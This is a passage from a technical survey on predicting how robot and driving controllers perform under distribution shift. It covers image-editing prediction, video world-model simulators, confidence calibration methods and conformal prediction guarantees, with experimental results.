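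Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on a real robot arm that grasped objects on a table. They trained two controllers on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink mat. One controller produced a continuous movement. The other, a hybrid, could also choose a point for a conventional motion planner to reach. Both succeeded in about 65% of ordinary runs. The researchers then considered twelve changed conditions: three colours of light, three mat colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. RoboART predicted the controllers' success in each condition from about 100 edited images, and the researchers then ran over 500 real trials, at least 20 per controller and condition.

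The average difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for the hybrid and 0.19 for the other controller. The rank correlations, which measure how well the predicted order of the conditions matched the real order, were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively.

The table height had the most surprising effect. A change of a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the demonstrations had included objects in many positions on the table. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference. RoboART correctly ranked the height change as the more harmful of the two conditions. The researchers simulated the new height simply by enlarging the part of each image that contained the table.

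Some of the error in these predictions comes from noise in the real trials. With 20 runs and a true success rate of 0.50, even a perfect prediction would differ from the observed rate by about 0.09 on average. Noise could therefore account for most of the hybrid's error of 0.10, but not for all of the other controller's 0.19.

The results also depend on settings that testers would have to choose in advance. RoboART averages the distance over several nearest neighbours in a reference set of ordinary images. Across the combinations of settings that Majumdar and colleagues tried, the error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 for the hybrid and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the other controller. The settings used for the main results had the lowest errors or tied for them. Testers couldn't compare these errors without trials in the new conditions.

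The researchers separately replaced the edited images with real ones from the changed conditions. The errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images, although there were only about 20 real images per condition. For the second controller, they had to loosen the threshold because the original one flagged most of the images, and they needed real trials to know that this was too many.

RoboART can't predict the effect of anything that the images from the start of a run don't show. If an object becomes heavier but looks the same, the distances don't change, so the prediction doesn't either. The same would be true of the stiff motors and delayed commands described earlier, and of an obstacle that appears halfway through a run. The image editing is also flawed, because it changes the colour of the light without changing the shadows, and an added object may not have the same shape in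 both cameras. Distances of this kind can also serve as alarms during a run, and they then reflect what has happened since the start.

Even so, the predictions were good enough to guide training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid's predicted success was lowest (blue light, a blue mat and the new table height). Retraining with them raised the hybrid's success rate two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold in the other light and mat colours, which the new demonstrations didn't include.

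### Running the controller inside a video model

RoboART runs the controller on single images, whereas a learned video simulator, also called a world model, can simulate a complete run. The simulator takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The controller responds to these images with new movements, and the cycle repeats.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues built such a simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) by further training Google's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. It generates matching views for the four cameras of a two-armed robot. Each simulated run lasts eight seconds, and people watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

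The first test covered eight versions of a vision-language-action controller on five familiar tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

For new conditions, an image editor altered the view from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo filled in the other three views. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. They tested four kinds of shift:

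| Shift | What changed | Predicted effect on the best controller | Comparison of five controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distractor | A soft toy of 3–4 inches | Among the smallest | Close match with real trials |
| Large distractor | A soft toy of 10–12 inches | Among the smallest | Close match with real trials |
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth | Larger | Close match with real trials |
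| New object | An unfamiliar object to pick up | Largest | Hard to separate, as all did badly |

The real trials supported this order of difficulty. The correlation between the predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it comes from only one controller and four kinds of shift. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. The simulated success rates were again lower than the real ones.

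The videos also showed how the controller failed. When the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. In other edited scenes, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both unsafe actions with props. A single video can expose such a hazard even if the simulator's success rates are wrong.

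Veo sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and it simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly. Like RoboART, it would also miss a hidden change in an object's weight, because its runs start from an edited image.

Other video simulators tend to make the opposite error and overestimate success. The simulators that *GroundedDream* (2026) uses for comparison did this most for the weakest controllers, which made weak and strong controllers look more alike, probably because the simulators' training recordings contained mostly successful runs. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a baseline simulator that showed failed grasps as successful. Based on a line fitted to its results, it would predict a success rate of about 18% for a controller that succeeds 10% of the time, but 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Both comparisons used a conventional physics simulator as the reference,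 not real trials.

This optimism varies greatly between models. In *MiraBench* (2026), researchers altered prompts so that the task should fail. Out of about 30 videos per model, one model still showed success in 60% and another in none.

A simulator can make such errors even when its images look realistic. For example, it might show an arm lifting a cup when the commanded movement would have missed the cup. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) joined 324,000 short generated segments into complete runs and matched these with real ones. A simulator's value for testing depended more on whether its images continued to follow the robot's actions over a long run than on how realistic they looked.

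### A correct ranking and a usable success rate

Most of these studies emphasise correlations. In *WorldGym*, simulated success rates correlate strongly with real ones and preserve the ranking of controllers. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, from 20 real and 50 simulated runs per controller. But the predicted rates can be far off even when the correlation is high. Suppose the camera-steered car finishes 60% of its laps at dusk, 50% in rain and 20% in fog, and a simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 0%. The ranking is correct and the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. An operator who requires a success rate of 50% would wrongly keep the car off the track at dusk and in rain. If a simulator's predictions were too high, the operator could approve conditions in which the car fails too often.

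Removing the average bias still leaves errors in individual predictions. The improved simulator in *DreamTrue* had a rank correlation of 0.94 over 24 combinations of task, difficulty and controller. Its average bias was only 0.4 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled, but its typical error for a single combination was 7.1 points, down from 12.9 for the baseline.

A ranking of conditions is enough to decide which to test first or where to collect more training data, as RoboART's retraining experiment showed. Deciding whether to let the machine run requires an accurate rate, and so far getting one requires some real trials in the target condition. Those trials can also be used to correct a simulator's bias in that condition.

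Corrections learned in other conditions help less. Garg and colleagues tested one on an estimator that predicts accuracy from the change in average confidence. They fitted the correction to labelled data from several shifts, then applied it to shifts with unfamiliar kinds of living things. It reduced the estimator's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, still higher than uncorrected ATC's 10.2.

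## How well do confidence ratings hold up on shifted data, and can they be repaired?

Confidence ratings can predict performance only if they fall when performance falls. In most tests so far they have fallen too little, and often they have also separated good runs from bad ones less reliably. Engineers can correct ratings that are too high by rescaling them, if they know how much to lower them. Correcting ratings that no longer rank good runs above bad ones requires new information.

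### Why ratings stay too high

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a car will stay on the track, a neural network computes a single number z, called a logit, and converts it into a rating:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a rating of 50%, a logit of 3 gives 95% and a logit of 6 gives 99.8%. A classifier with many classes computes one logit per class, and its rating depends on how far the highest logit exceeds the others.

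Training tends to push logits too far from zero, even without any shift in the data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the score that training usually minimises. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower this score further only by becoming more confident. In one of the paper's image classifiers, the last stage of training cut the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but raised the NLL on those images. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer networks, including a language model with 8 billion parameters. In that study, one image classifier's calibration error was lowest after 60 of 200 passes through the data, and by the end the classifier had almost no low-confidence cases left.

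A network's logits can stay far from zero, and its confidence high, on inputs unlike its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gap between the highest logit and the others then grows linearly with the multiplier, so the confidence approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have logits with identical slopes.

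Some other designs avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues showed that a network based on distances to its training examples gives all classes nearly equal probability when the input is far from all those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed extra class also keeps confidence from growing without limit.

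The theorem doesn't directly cover camera images, because pixel values can't grow past a maximum, and darkness scales them down. It explains why we can't count on a network to become unsure when an input is strange, but it doesn't prove that the network will be overconfident at dusk.

A correction fitted to source data can also be wrong for target data. Suppose that in daylight, 95% of the moments with a raw rating of 0.99 turn out safe. Engineers can correct the rating by lowering it to 0.95. If only 75% of the moments with that raw rating are safe at dusk, the same correction still gives 0.95, which is 20 percentage points too high.

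Finally, the success rate itself changes. Suppose the camera-steered car has a calibrated rating in daylight, when it finishes 90% of its laps, and finishes only 60% at dusk. Suppose also that the ratings of finished laps are distributed as before, and so are those of failed laps. By Bayes' rule, the logit of every rating should then fall by the same amount:

ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.6/0.4) = 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79

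A rating of 95% should become 76%, and a rating of 50% should become 14%. But engineers can calculate these corrected ratings only if they know the success rate at dusk.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Two standard corrections adjust the logit and leave the network as it is. Platt scaling replaces the rating with

q = σ(az + b)

where engineers choose a and b to minimise the NLL on the calibration set. Temperature scaling uses one number, the temperature T:

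q = σ(z/T)

For a yes-or-no rating, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Temperatures above 1 pull ratings towards 0.5. For example, a rating of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Dividing that by a temperature of 3 gives a logit of 0.98, which corresponds to a rating of about 0.73.

Temperature scaling works well when the test data resemble the calibration set, as Guo and colleagues assume they do. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of their classifiers from 16.5% to 1.3%. A version of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters raised the same classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, because it fitted accidental features of the calibration set.

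Correcting the car's ratings at dusk requires subtracting 1.79 from every logit, which temperature scaling can't do. It leaves a rating of 50% unchanged and can't lower a rating of 95% below 50%, even if the car fails most of the laps with that rating. Platt scaling can lower either rating below 50%, but only with the right value of b.

Neither correction can fix ratings that rank laps in the wrong order. Suppose the car fails a lap rated 0.95 and finishes one rated 0.80. At a temperature of 3, the ratings become 0.73 and 0.61, so the failed lap still has the higher one. Applying the same temperature to every lap, or Platt scaling with a positive a, never changes the order or the AUROC. Changing the order requires other evidence, such as how unfamiliar the image is.

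### Early tests on image classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of confidence ratings on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths, to two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each collection, the table gives the median ECE over the distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

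| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but its error grew quickly as the distortions became stronger. The ensembles, which average the outputs of networks trained from different random starting points, did better. Networks that agree on familiar images may disagree on strange ones, and then their average is less confident. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

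The results were different for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of its input categories. Temperature scaling had helped on the original data, but on the altered data it made the confidence ratings worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than that of a single uncorrected network.

The networks were small by current standards, and each input was independent of the last. The tests showed that good calibration on source data is weak evidence of good calibration on other data, but they couldn't show what happens when a machine's own errors change the next image it receives.

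### A small car with four faults

Mao and colleagues tested confidence ratings in a closed loop on a DonkeyCar. The car drove around a 20-metre indoor track while an overhead camera recorded its distance from the centre line. A frame counted as unsafe if that distance exceeded a limit. The safety predictor, a neural network separate from the controller, predicted whether the car would be safe up to 50 frames ahead.

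The researchers recorded 25 driving sequences of about 750 frames each under normal conditions. They used 68% of this data for training, 16% for calibration and 16% for testing. They also recorded the car with four real faults that were absent from the training and calibration data: darkness, blur, random noise in the steering and throttle commands, and delayed or frozen images.

The table gives the results, averaged over the prediction horizons. The AUROC is for the uncorrected predictor, and the other rows give the ECE.

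| | Normal | Darkness | Blur | Noisy commands | Delays | Mean of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.944 | 0.676 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.742 |
| ECE, no correction | – | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| ECE, temperature scaling | – | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| ECE, density-aware | – | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| ECE, anomaly-based | 0.121 | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

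The rating became worse at ranking safe and unsafe moments, and its values were further from the true frequencies. It could get worse even when the car didn't drive worse. In these recordings, darkness worsened the rating most, although 63% of the frames in darkness were safe, compared with 53% of the normal frames.

The predictor's confidence was barely better than chance at detecting shifted frames, with an AUROC of 0.542. A second network did much better. It had learned to compress and rebuild normal images, so it rebuilt unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of its error distinguished shifted frames from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.830.

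Mao and colleagues used this error to set the temperature separately for each moment:

T = Tₖ · exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

Here Tₖ is the ordinary temperature for predictions k frames ahead, ρ is the image anomaly score and δ is the anomaly score for the car's dynamics. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each score affects the temperature. If Tₖ is 1 and the weighted scores add up to 1.1, the temperature is 3 and a rating of 0.95 becomes 0.73. If both scores are instead zero, the rating stays at 0.95.

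Unlike a fixed temperature, this correction can change the ranking. A rating of 0.95 on a strange image can fall to 0.73, below a rating of 0.80 on a familiar one. But the researchers report only calibration errors for the corrected ratings, so it is unknown whether the new ranking was better. The correction can't move a rating across 0.5.

The researchers fitted the two weights using artificial changes to the recorded images, such as added fog, frost or pixelation, and to the recorded driving, such as pairing images with commands from another sequence. They left out anything resembling the four real faults, so the weights had to carry over to new kinds of change. The weights should carry over if the chance of safety depends on the raw rating and the anomaly scores but not on the kind of change that produced them. That assumption would fail for something new but harmless, such as a bright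 poster beside the track, which could raise the image score and cause a false alarm.

The density-aware method in the table comes from *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023). It also raises the temperature for unfamiliar inputs, but it measures unfamiliarity using the predictor's internal representations. In the DonkeyCar version, software finds the ten stored examples whose representations are closest to that of the current input, converts their average distance into a score d from 0 to 1, and multiplies the temperature by e^(2d). The highest score multiplies the temperature by about 7.4, which lowers a confidence rating of 0.95 to 0.60.

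The anomaly-based method's ECE was 37% lower than the density-aware method's, but part of this gain came from averaging the predictor's ratings over the original image and eight slightly altered copies. The ECE was 0.142 with anomaly scores but no averaging, still 23% below the density-aware method's, and 0.162 with averaging but no anomaly scores. The comparison also favours the anomaly-based method because its weights were fitted to artificial shifts, whereas the strength of the density correction was fixed in advance.

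The dynamics score added almost nothing. It combines 12 measurements of the steering and of a learned model's uncertainty about what comes next, and the researchers designed it to catch faults that images miss. With averaging and the image score already in use, adding it left the mean ECE at 0.116 (p = 0.66). On this car, faults in the commands soon changed the camera images. The dynamics score slightly improved detection of noisy commands, raising the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.843, but the repeated model runs it requires accounted for about 80% of the extra computing time when the software processed each frame from scratch.

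All these results come from one car on one track. The significance tests compare 20 pairs of results, from four faults and five random splits of the calibration data, but every split uses the same test drives. The study's error bars have the same weakness.

The corrected rating's ECE of 0.121 under normal conditions is also high, and slightly above its average under the faults. We can't tell whether the correction helped or hurt on normal data without the uncorrected predictor's ECE on that data. The correction may sometimes soften good ratings, because the image score rises above zero whenever the rebuilding error exceeds its normal average, as it does in many ordinary frames. The score also reaches its maximum at two standard deviations above that average, so a dim room and near-total darkness could produce the same temperature.

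### Familiarity as the rating itself

*VLAConf* rates a robot arm's whole attempt at a task. It builds the rating from unfamiliarity instead of using unfamiliarity to correct an existing rating. A small network receives the internal representation of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the arm's position and the step count so far. The step count matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the arm has lifted the object.

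The small network trains only on successful demonstrations. Each moment in them gets a random list of 64 values, each either +1 or −1, and the network learns to output that list. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average squared output is 1. If it occurs n times, each time with a different random list, the best single output is the average of the lists, in which most of the values cancel. For each position in the list, the expected squared output is

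E[((c₁ + … + cₙ)/n)²] = n/n² = 1/n

where c₁ to cₙ are the random values at that position. A situation that occurs 100 times therefore gives about 0.01. The score adds up the 64 squared outputs, so it is low for familiar situations and high for rare ones. The derivation doesn't cover situations that never occur in the demonstrations. Their scores depend on how the network extrapolates.

Platt scaling then turns the average or highest score so far into a probability of success. This step needs the outcomes of some of the robot's own attempts, including failures.

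On the ordinary tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, the developers compared this rating with the constant baseline, which always equals the success rate in the calibration set. They used the controller π0.5 and three groups of tasks, with 50 calibration runs and 450 test runs in each group.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rating | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| *VLAConf* | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

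*VLAConf* has the higher ECE, but its ability to rank the failures gives it the better Brier score.

The developers then tested it on LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, two altered versions of LIBERO. They refitted the Platt scaling with outcomes from each altered suite before testing on other runs from the same suite. The test therefore shows whether the underlying score stays informative under a shift, not whether a rating calibrated on ordinary tasks would still be right.

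Refitting alone can make a rating look well calibrated. When LIBERO-Pro changed the task, the controller OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 2.4% of runs, and the ratings given before the arm moved had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.003. A calibrator fitted to outcomes from such runs can get an error this low by rating every run at about 2%.

The developers don't report AUROC under shift, but the Brier scores give some indication of how well the confidence rating separates successful runs from failed ones. For comparison, the table includes the Brier score of a constant rating set to the success rate under each kind of change. This score is calculated from the published success rates and averaged over the kinds of change.

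| Benchmark and controller | Success rate | Constant rating | *VLAConf* before the run | *VLAConf* during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, OpenVLA-OFT | 50% | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| LIBERO-Pro, π0.5 | 67% | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.025 |
| LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT | 34% | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.033 |
| LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 54% | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.041 |

Before the arm moves, the rating is no better than the constant. It might still reflect which kinds of change are hard, but it barely helps in choosing which runs to start under a particular change. During the run, it is far better than the constant. The earlier method from *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* averages confidence over reworded instructions. It scored 0.165 during the run on LIBERO-Pro with OpenVLA-OFT, about the same as a constant.

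Part of the improvement during the run may come from the timing of the measurement. The developers rate each run at its halfway point, which is half the time to first success for a successful run and presumably half the time limit, usually a later point, for a failed one. The rating uses the highest score so far, which tends to increase as the run goes on. Failed runs could therefore get lower ratings partly because they are rated later. Rating all runs at the same fixed times after the start would settle this.

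The results on a real arm are weaker. In 151 runs across three tasks, the Brier scores were 0.053 for putting a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Giving every run of a task the same rating, equal to that task's success rate, would have scored slightly better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Those success rates were known only after the runs, and the samples are small, but the results show no sign of the large advantage seen in simulation.

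### Detecting objects in bad weather and another city

A self-driving car also assigns a confidence rating to each object it detects. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied two detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. One uses cameras and the other uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers. They measured calibration error as the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that match a real object.

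The density-aware method estimates how common an object's internal representation was among correct detections in the training data, and the calibrator uses this estimate together with the confidence rating. The method needs no examples of the shift. Even in normal driving, some objects are more unusual than others, and the calibrator can learn from these differences how reliability changes with familiarity.

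The researchers calibrated the detectors on normal data and tested them on data with ten kinds of corruption at three strengths. They also trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The table gives the calibration errors in per cent, with a separate correction for each class of object. Isotonic regression groups the ratings and replaces each one with the success rate in its group.

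| | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, corrupted | Camera, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.0 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Temperature scaling with density | 9.7 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Platt scaling | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Platt scaling with density | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.4 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 7.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

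Adding density helped in every comparison, but under corruption it improved on the better ordinary corrections by only about 0.2 points. Correcting each class separately helped more, and with isotonic regression it reduced the camera detector's error under corruption from 12.0% to 7.4%. Density made a larger difference in Singapore, where adding it to isotonic regression reduced error from 5.1% to 3.6%, although this result comes from a single pair of cities. Even the best result under corruption was more than twice the camera detector's 3.0% error on normal data.

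Ensembles, which had done best in many of the 2019 tests, did poorly here. In normal conditions, an ensemble of six camera detectors had a calibration error of 9.1%, compared with 8.6% for a single uncorrected detector. The ensemble also found objects less accurately. The software that combined the six sets of boxes often merged neighbouring objects.

These ratings are for individual objects. A car can miss a distant traffic cone without any effect on its driving, so calibrating them better doesn't show that the car can predict its own failures.

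### What each repair needs

The most important practical difference between these repairs is whether they require outcomes from the new conditions, artificial shifts, or neither.

| Repair | Outcomes from the target? | Artificial shifts? | Result under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on source data | No | No | DonkeyCar ECE falls from 0.274 to 0.218 |
| Density-aware calibration | No | No | DonkeyCar ECE of 0.184 |
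| Ensemble | No | No | Median ImageNet ECE falls from 0.102 to 0.032 |
| Anomaly-based temperature | No | Yes | DonkeyCar ECE of 0.142, or 0.116 with image averaging |
| *VLAConf* with refitted Platt scaling | Yes | No | ECE of 0.020 to 0.043 on the shifted LIBERO suites |

The ECE values in different rows come from different tasks, so only the DonkeyCar results are directly comparable.

Repairs that need neither outcomes nor artificial shifts are the easiest to prepare. Another such repair adapts the predictor to unlabelled images from the new conditions. In a 2025 study of safety prediction, Mao and colleagues adjusted the predictor to give more decisive answers on these images, and reported high accuracy and far fewer false positives under shift. But this adjustment also makes the predictor more confident, so if it is wrong in the new conditions, it could become more overconfident.

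Fitting a correction on artificially shifted images sets how much it lowers confidence ratings for unfamiliar images. On the DonkeyCar, a correction fitted this way also worked for four different faults. It probably won't work for changes that the images don't show, such as an object that becomes heavier but looks the same, and density-aware calibration has the same limitation.

Outcomes from the target can reveal a hidden fault of this kind and how far the average rating has to fall, but collecting them requires real runs. If the camera-steered car finishes 30 of 50 laps at dusk, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so a rating refitted to those laps could still be more than ten points off. The laps also don't show what the rating should be in fog.

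Before refitting, engineers should check the rating's AUROC on the new outcomes. If it is still well above 0.5, Platt scaling may be enough to make the rating useful again. If it is close to 0.5, they need a different signal.

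## Which statistical guarantees survive a shift?

Engineers can test a repaired confidence rating, but none of the repairs described so far guarantees an error rate. Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often the truth falls outside a margin around a model's predictions. It sets the margin using a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept apart from training. The limit holds for any model and any distribution of data, as long as new cases resemble the calibration cases. A distribution shift breaks that condition, but several extensions keep part of the guarantee by replacing the condition with another.

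### From nine laps to a guarantee

Suppose a program predicts how far the camera-steered car will stray from the centre line on each lap. Its builders want a margin that covers the prediction error on 80% of future laps. The standard method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the program on some of the recorded laps and keep K others for calibration.
2. Compute the prediction error on each calibration lap and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
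3. Calculate p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable error rate.
4. Use the pth smallest error as the margin C.

If the errors on nine calibration laps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 cm, and δ is 0.2, then p is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 11 cm.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the proof, which is an argument about ranks. Rank the error on the next lap among the other nine. If the order of the ten laps carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It is within the margin if it takes one of the first eight, so the probability is 8/10. In general,

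P(R₀ ≤ C) ≥ p/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

where R₀ is the new error. Statisticians call the condition exchangeability, and independent laps under the same conditions satisfy it. The proof doesn't require the program to be accurate, because a poor program simply gets a wide margin. But it does require enough calibration laps, at least (1 − δ)/δ of them. That is 9 laps for an error rate of 10% and 99 for an error rate of 1%. With fewer, the margin is infinite.

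At dusk, the program may make larger errors than it ever did in daylight. If so, the new error is more likely to rank tenth than first, and the proof fails because it relies on every rank being equally likely.

### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

Coverage is the share of new cases that fall within the margin. The 80% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the builders might have collected, but they have only one. If its nine laps went unusually well, the margin is too narrow. According to Lindemann and colleagues, true coverage across calibration sets follows a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − v and v, where v is (K + 1)δ rounded down. With nine laps, there is about a 20% chance that true coverage is below 70%. With 999 laps, coverage is between about 77.5% and 82.5% for 95% of calibration sets. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with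 Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) calibrated an alarm for a 4% error rate and got 4.4% with their calibration set.

Builders who want protection against an unlucky set can calibrate at a stricter level,

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / 2K)

where β is the acceptable chance of an unlucky set. With 999 laps and a β of 5%, they would calibrate for 84% coverage to be 95% confident of at least 80%.

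The 80% is also an average over situations, so coverage can be poor in a rare one such as fog. Dividing each error by a prediction of its size makes the margin wider on difficult laps, but the guarantee is still only an average. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for every possible input is impossible without further assumptions. If there are only a few situations, engineers can calibrate for each one separately, but each needs enough calibration laps of its own.

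### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that the guarantee can survive a covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Engineers must know the likelihood ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

which is how many times more common input x is on the target than on the source. Each calibration case then gets the weight

πᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₀) + w(x₁) + … + w(x_K))

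where x₀ is the new input. The margin is the smallest C for which the calibration cases with errors up to C have a total weight of at least 1 − δ. If all the ratios are equal, this gives the ordinary margin.

Suppose a third of the source laps and two thirds of the target laps are run in dim light. The ratio is then 2 for dim laps and 0.5 for bright ones. Three of the nine calibration laps were dim, with errors of 4, 11 and 15 cm. If the next lap is also dim, the ratios for all ten laps add up to 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11. The calibration laps with errors up to 11 cm contribute 7 of this, or 64%, which is too little. Including the 15 cm lap brings the share to 82%, so the margin rises from 11 to 15 cm.

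Reweighting makes the margin less stable, because it now depends mostly on three laps. By a standard formula, the nine weighted laps carry about as much information as six equally weighted ones. If a condition never occurs in the source data, its ratio is infinite and there are no calibration cases to reweight. Engineers can find the ratio by counting for two levels of light, but for camera images they have to estimate it with another model, and any error in the estimate weakens the guarantee.

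The assumption also excludes steering faults and others that change the outcome without changing the first image.

### A margin for any target within a stated distance

Robust conformal prediction allows any kind of change, provided that the target is close enough to the source. One measure of closeness is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose this distance is at most e. "The error is within the margin" is one such event, so its probability can be at most e lower on the target:

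P_target(R₀ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ − e

To keep the error rate on the target at or below δ, engineers therefore calibrate at δ − e. This is impossible if e is larger than δ, because a share e of the target cases could have larger errors than any source case, and no finite margin calculated from source data is guaranteed to cover them.

Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated F-16 fighter. It must stay above 100 feet and fly no faster than 650 feet per second when below 300 feet. Partway through each flight, a program predicts the rest of the flight and estimates how comfortably the aircraft will meet these requirements. A conformal margin turns the estimate into a lower bound.

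The calibration flights start at an average altitude of 1,000 feet and an average speed of 650 feet per second, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. In the shifted flights, the averages are 998 and 651, a shift of only a fifth of a standard deviation in each. The survey estimates the distance at about 0.129, and the exact formula for normal distributions gives 0.112. Both figures exceed 0.10, so a 10% error target cannot be guaranteed. Using 0.129, a 20% target requires calibrating at about 7%. With 700 calibration flights, the margin is then the 652nd smallest error instead of the 561st.

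Coverage falls by the full e only if the whole difference between the distributions consists of errors beyond the margin. A slightly lower start, for example, may have almost no effect on the predictions, and the robust margin is then much wider than necessary.

Total variation can also be large for shifts that are easy to correct. If every error grows by 3 cm, the distance can be close to 1, although adding 3 cm to the margin would be enough. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is 3 cm in this case. It is at most r if each source error can be matched with a target error no more than r away, and the robust margin is then C + r.

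### How could anyone know the distance in advance?

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge in *When Environments Shift* (2026) that engineers can't know the size of the shift without some prior knowledge. Comparing images rarely helps, because brightness alone can put the total variation distance between daylight and dusk images at 1. The guarantee requires only the distance between the distributions of prediction errors, which can't be larger than the distance between the distributions of the data that produced them and is often much smaller. But to measure the errors at dusk, engineers need outcomes recorded at dusk to compare with the predictions.

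Engineers who have those outcomes may not need the robust method. Nine independent laps at dusk are enough to calibrate directly for a 10% error rate, although the margin would vary greatly between sets of nine. A distance estimated from nine laps would also be uncertain, and the guarantee holds only if the true distance is no larger than the stated one. Engineers can instead treat the distance as a setting and increase it until the machine seems cautious enough, but the resulting safety margin has no known error rate.

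Rahaman and colleagues try to make the distance smaller by generating calibration data for the current conditions. In their simulation, a car drives along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The car first measures how fast the obstacles are moving sideways. A generative model then produces typical prediction errors for that sideways speed, and the planner uses them to calculate its margin. The researchers trained the model on five environments with different obstacle paths and tested it on those and five others, mostly in between. They compared four margins, each with a 90% coverage target:

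- one from a single fixed set of calibration data
- one from generated data alone
- one from generated data plus an allowance estimated from test data
- one from generated data plus an allowance calculated from the generative model's measured error

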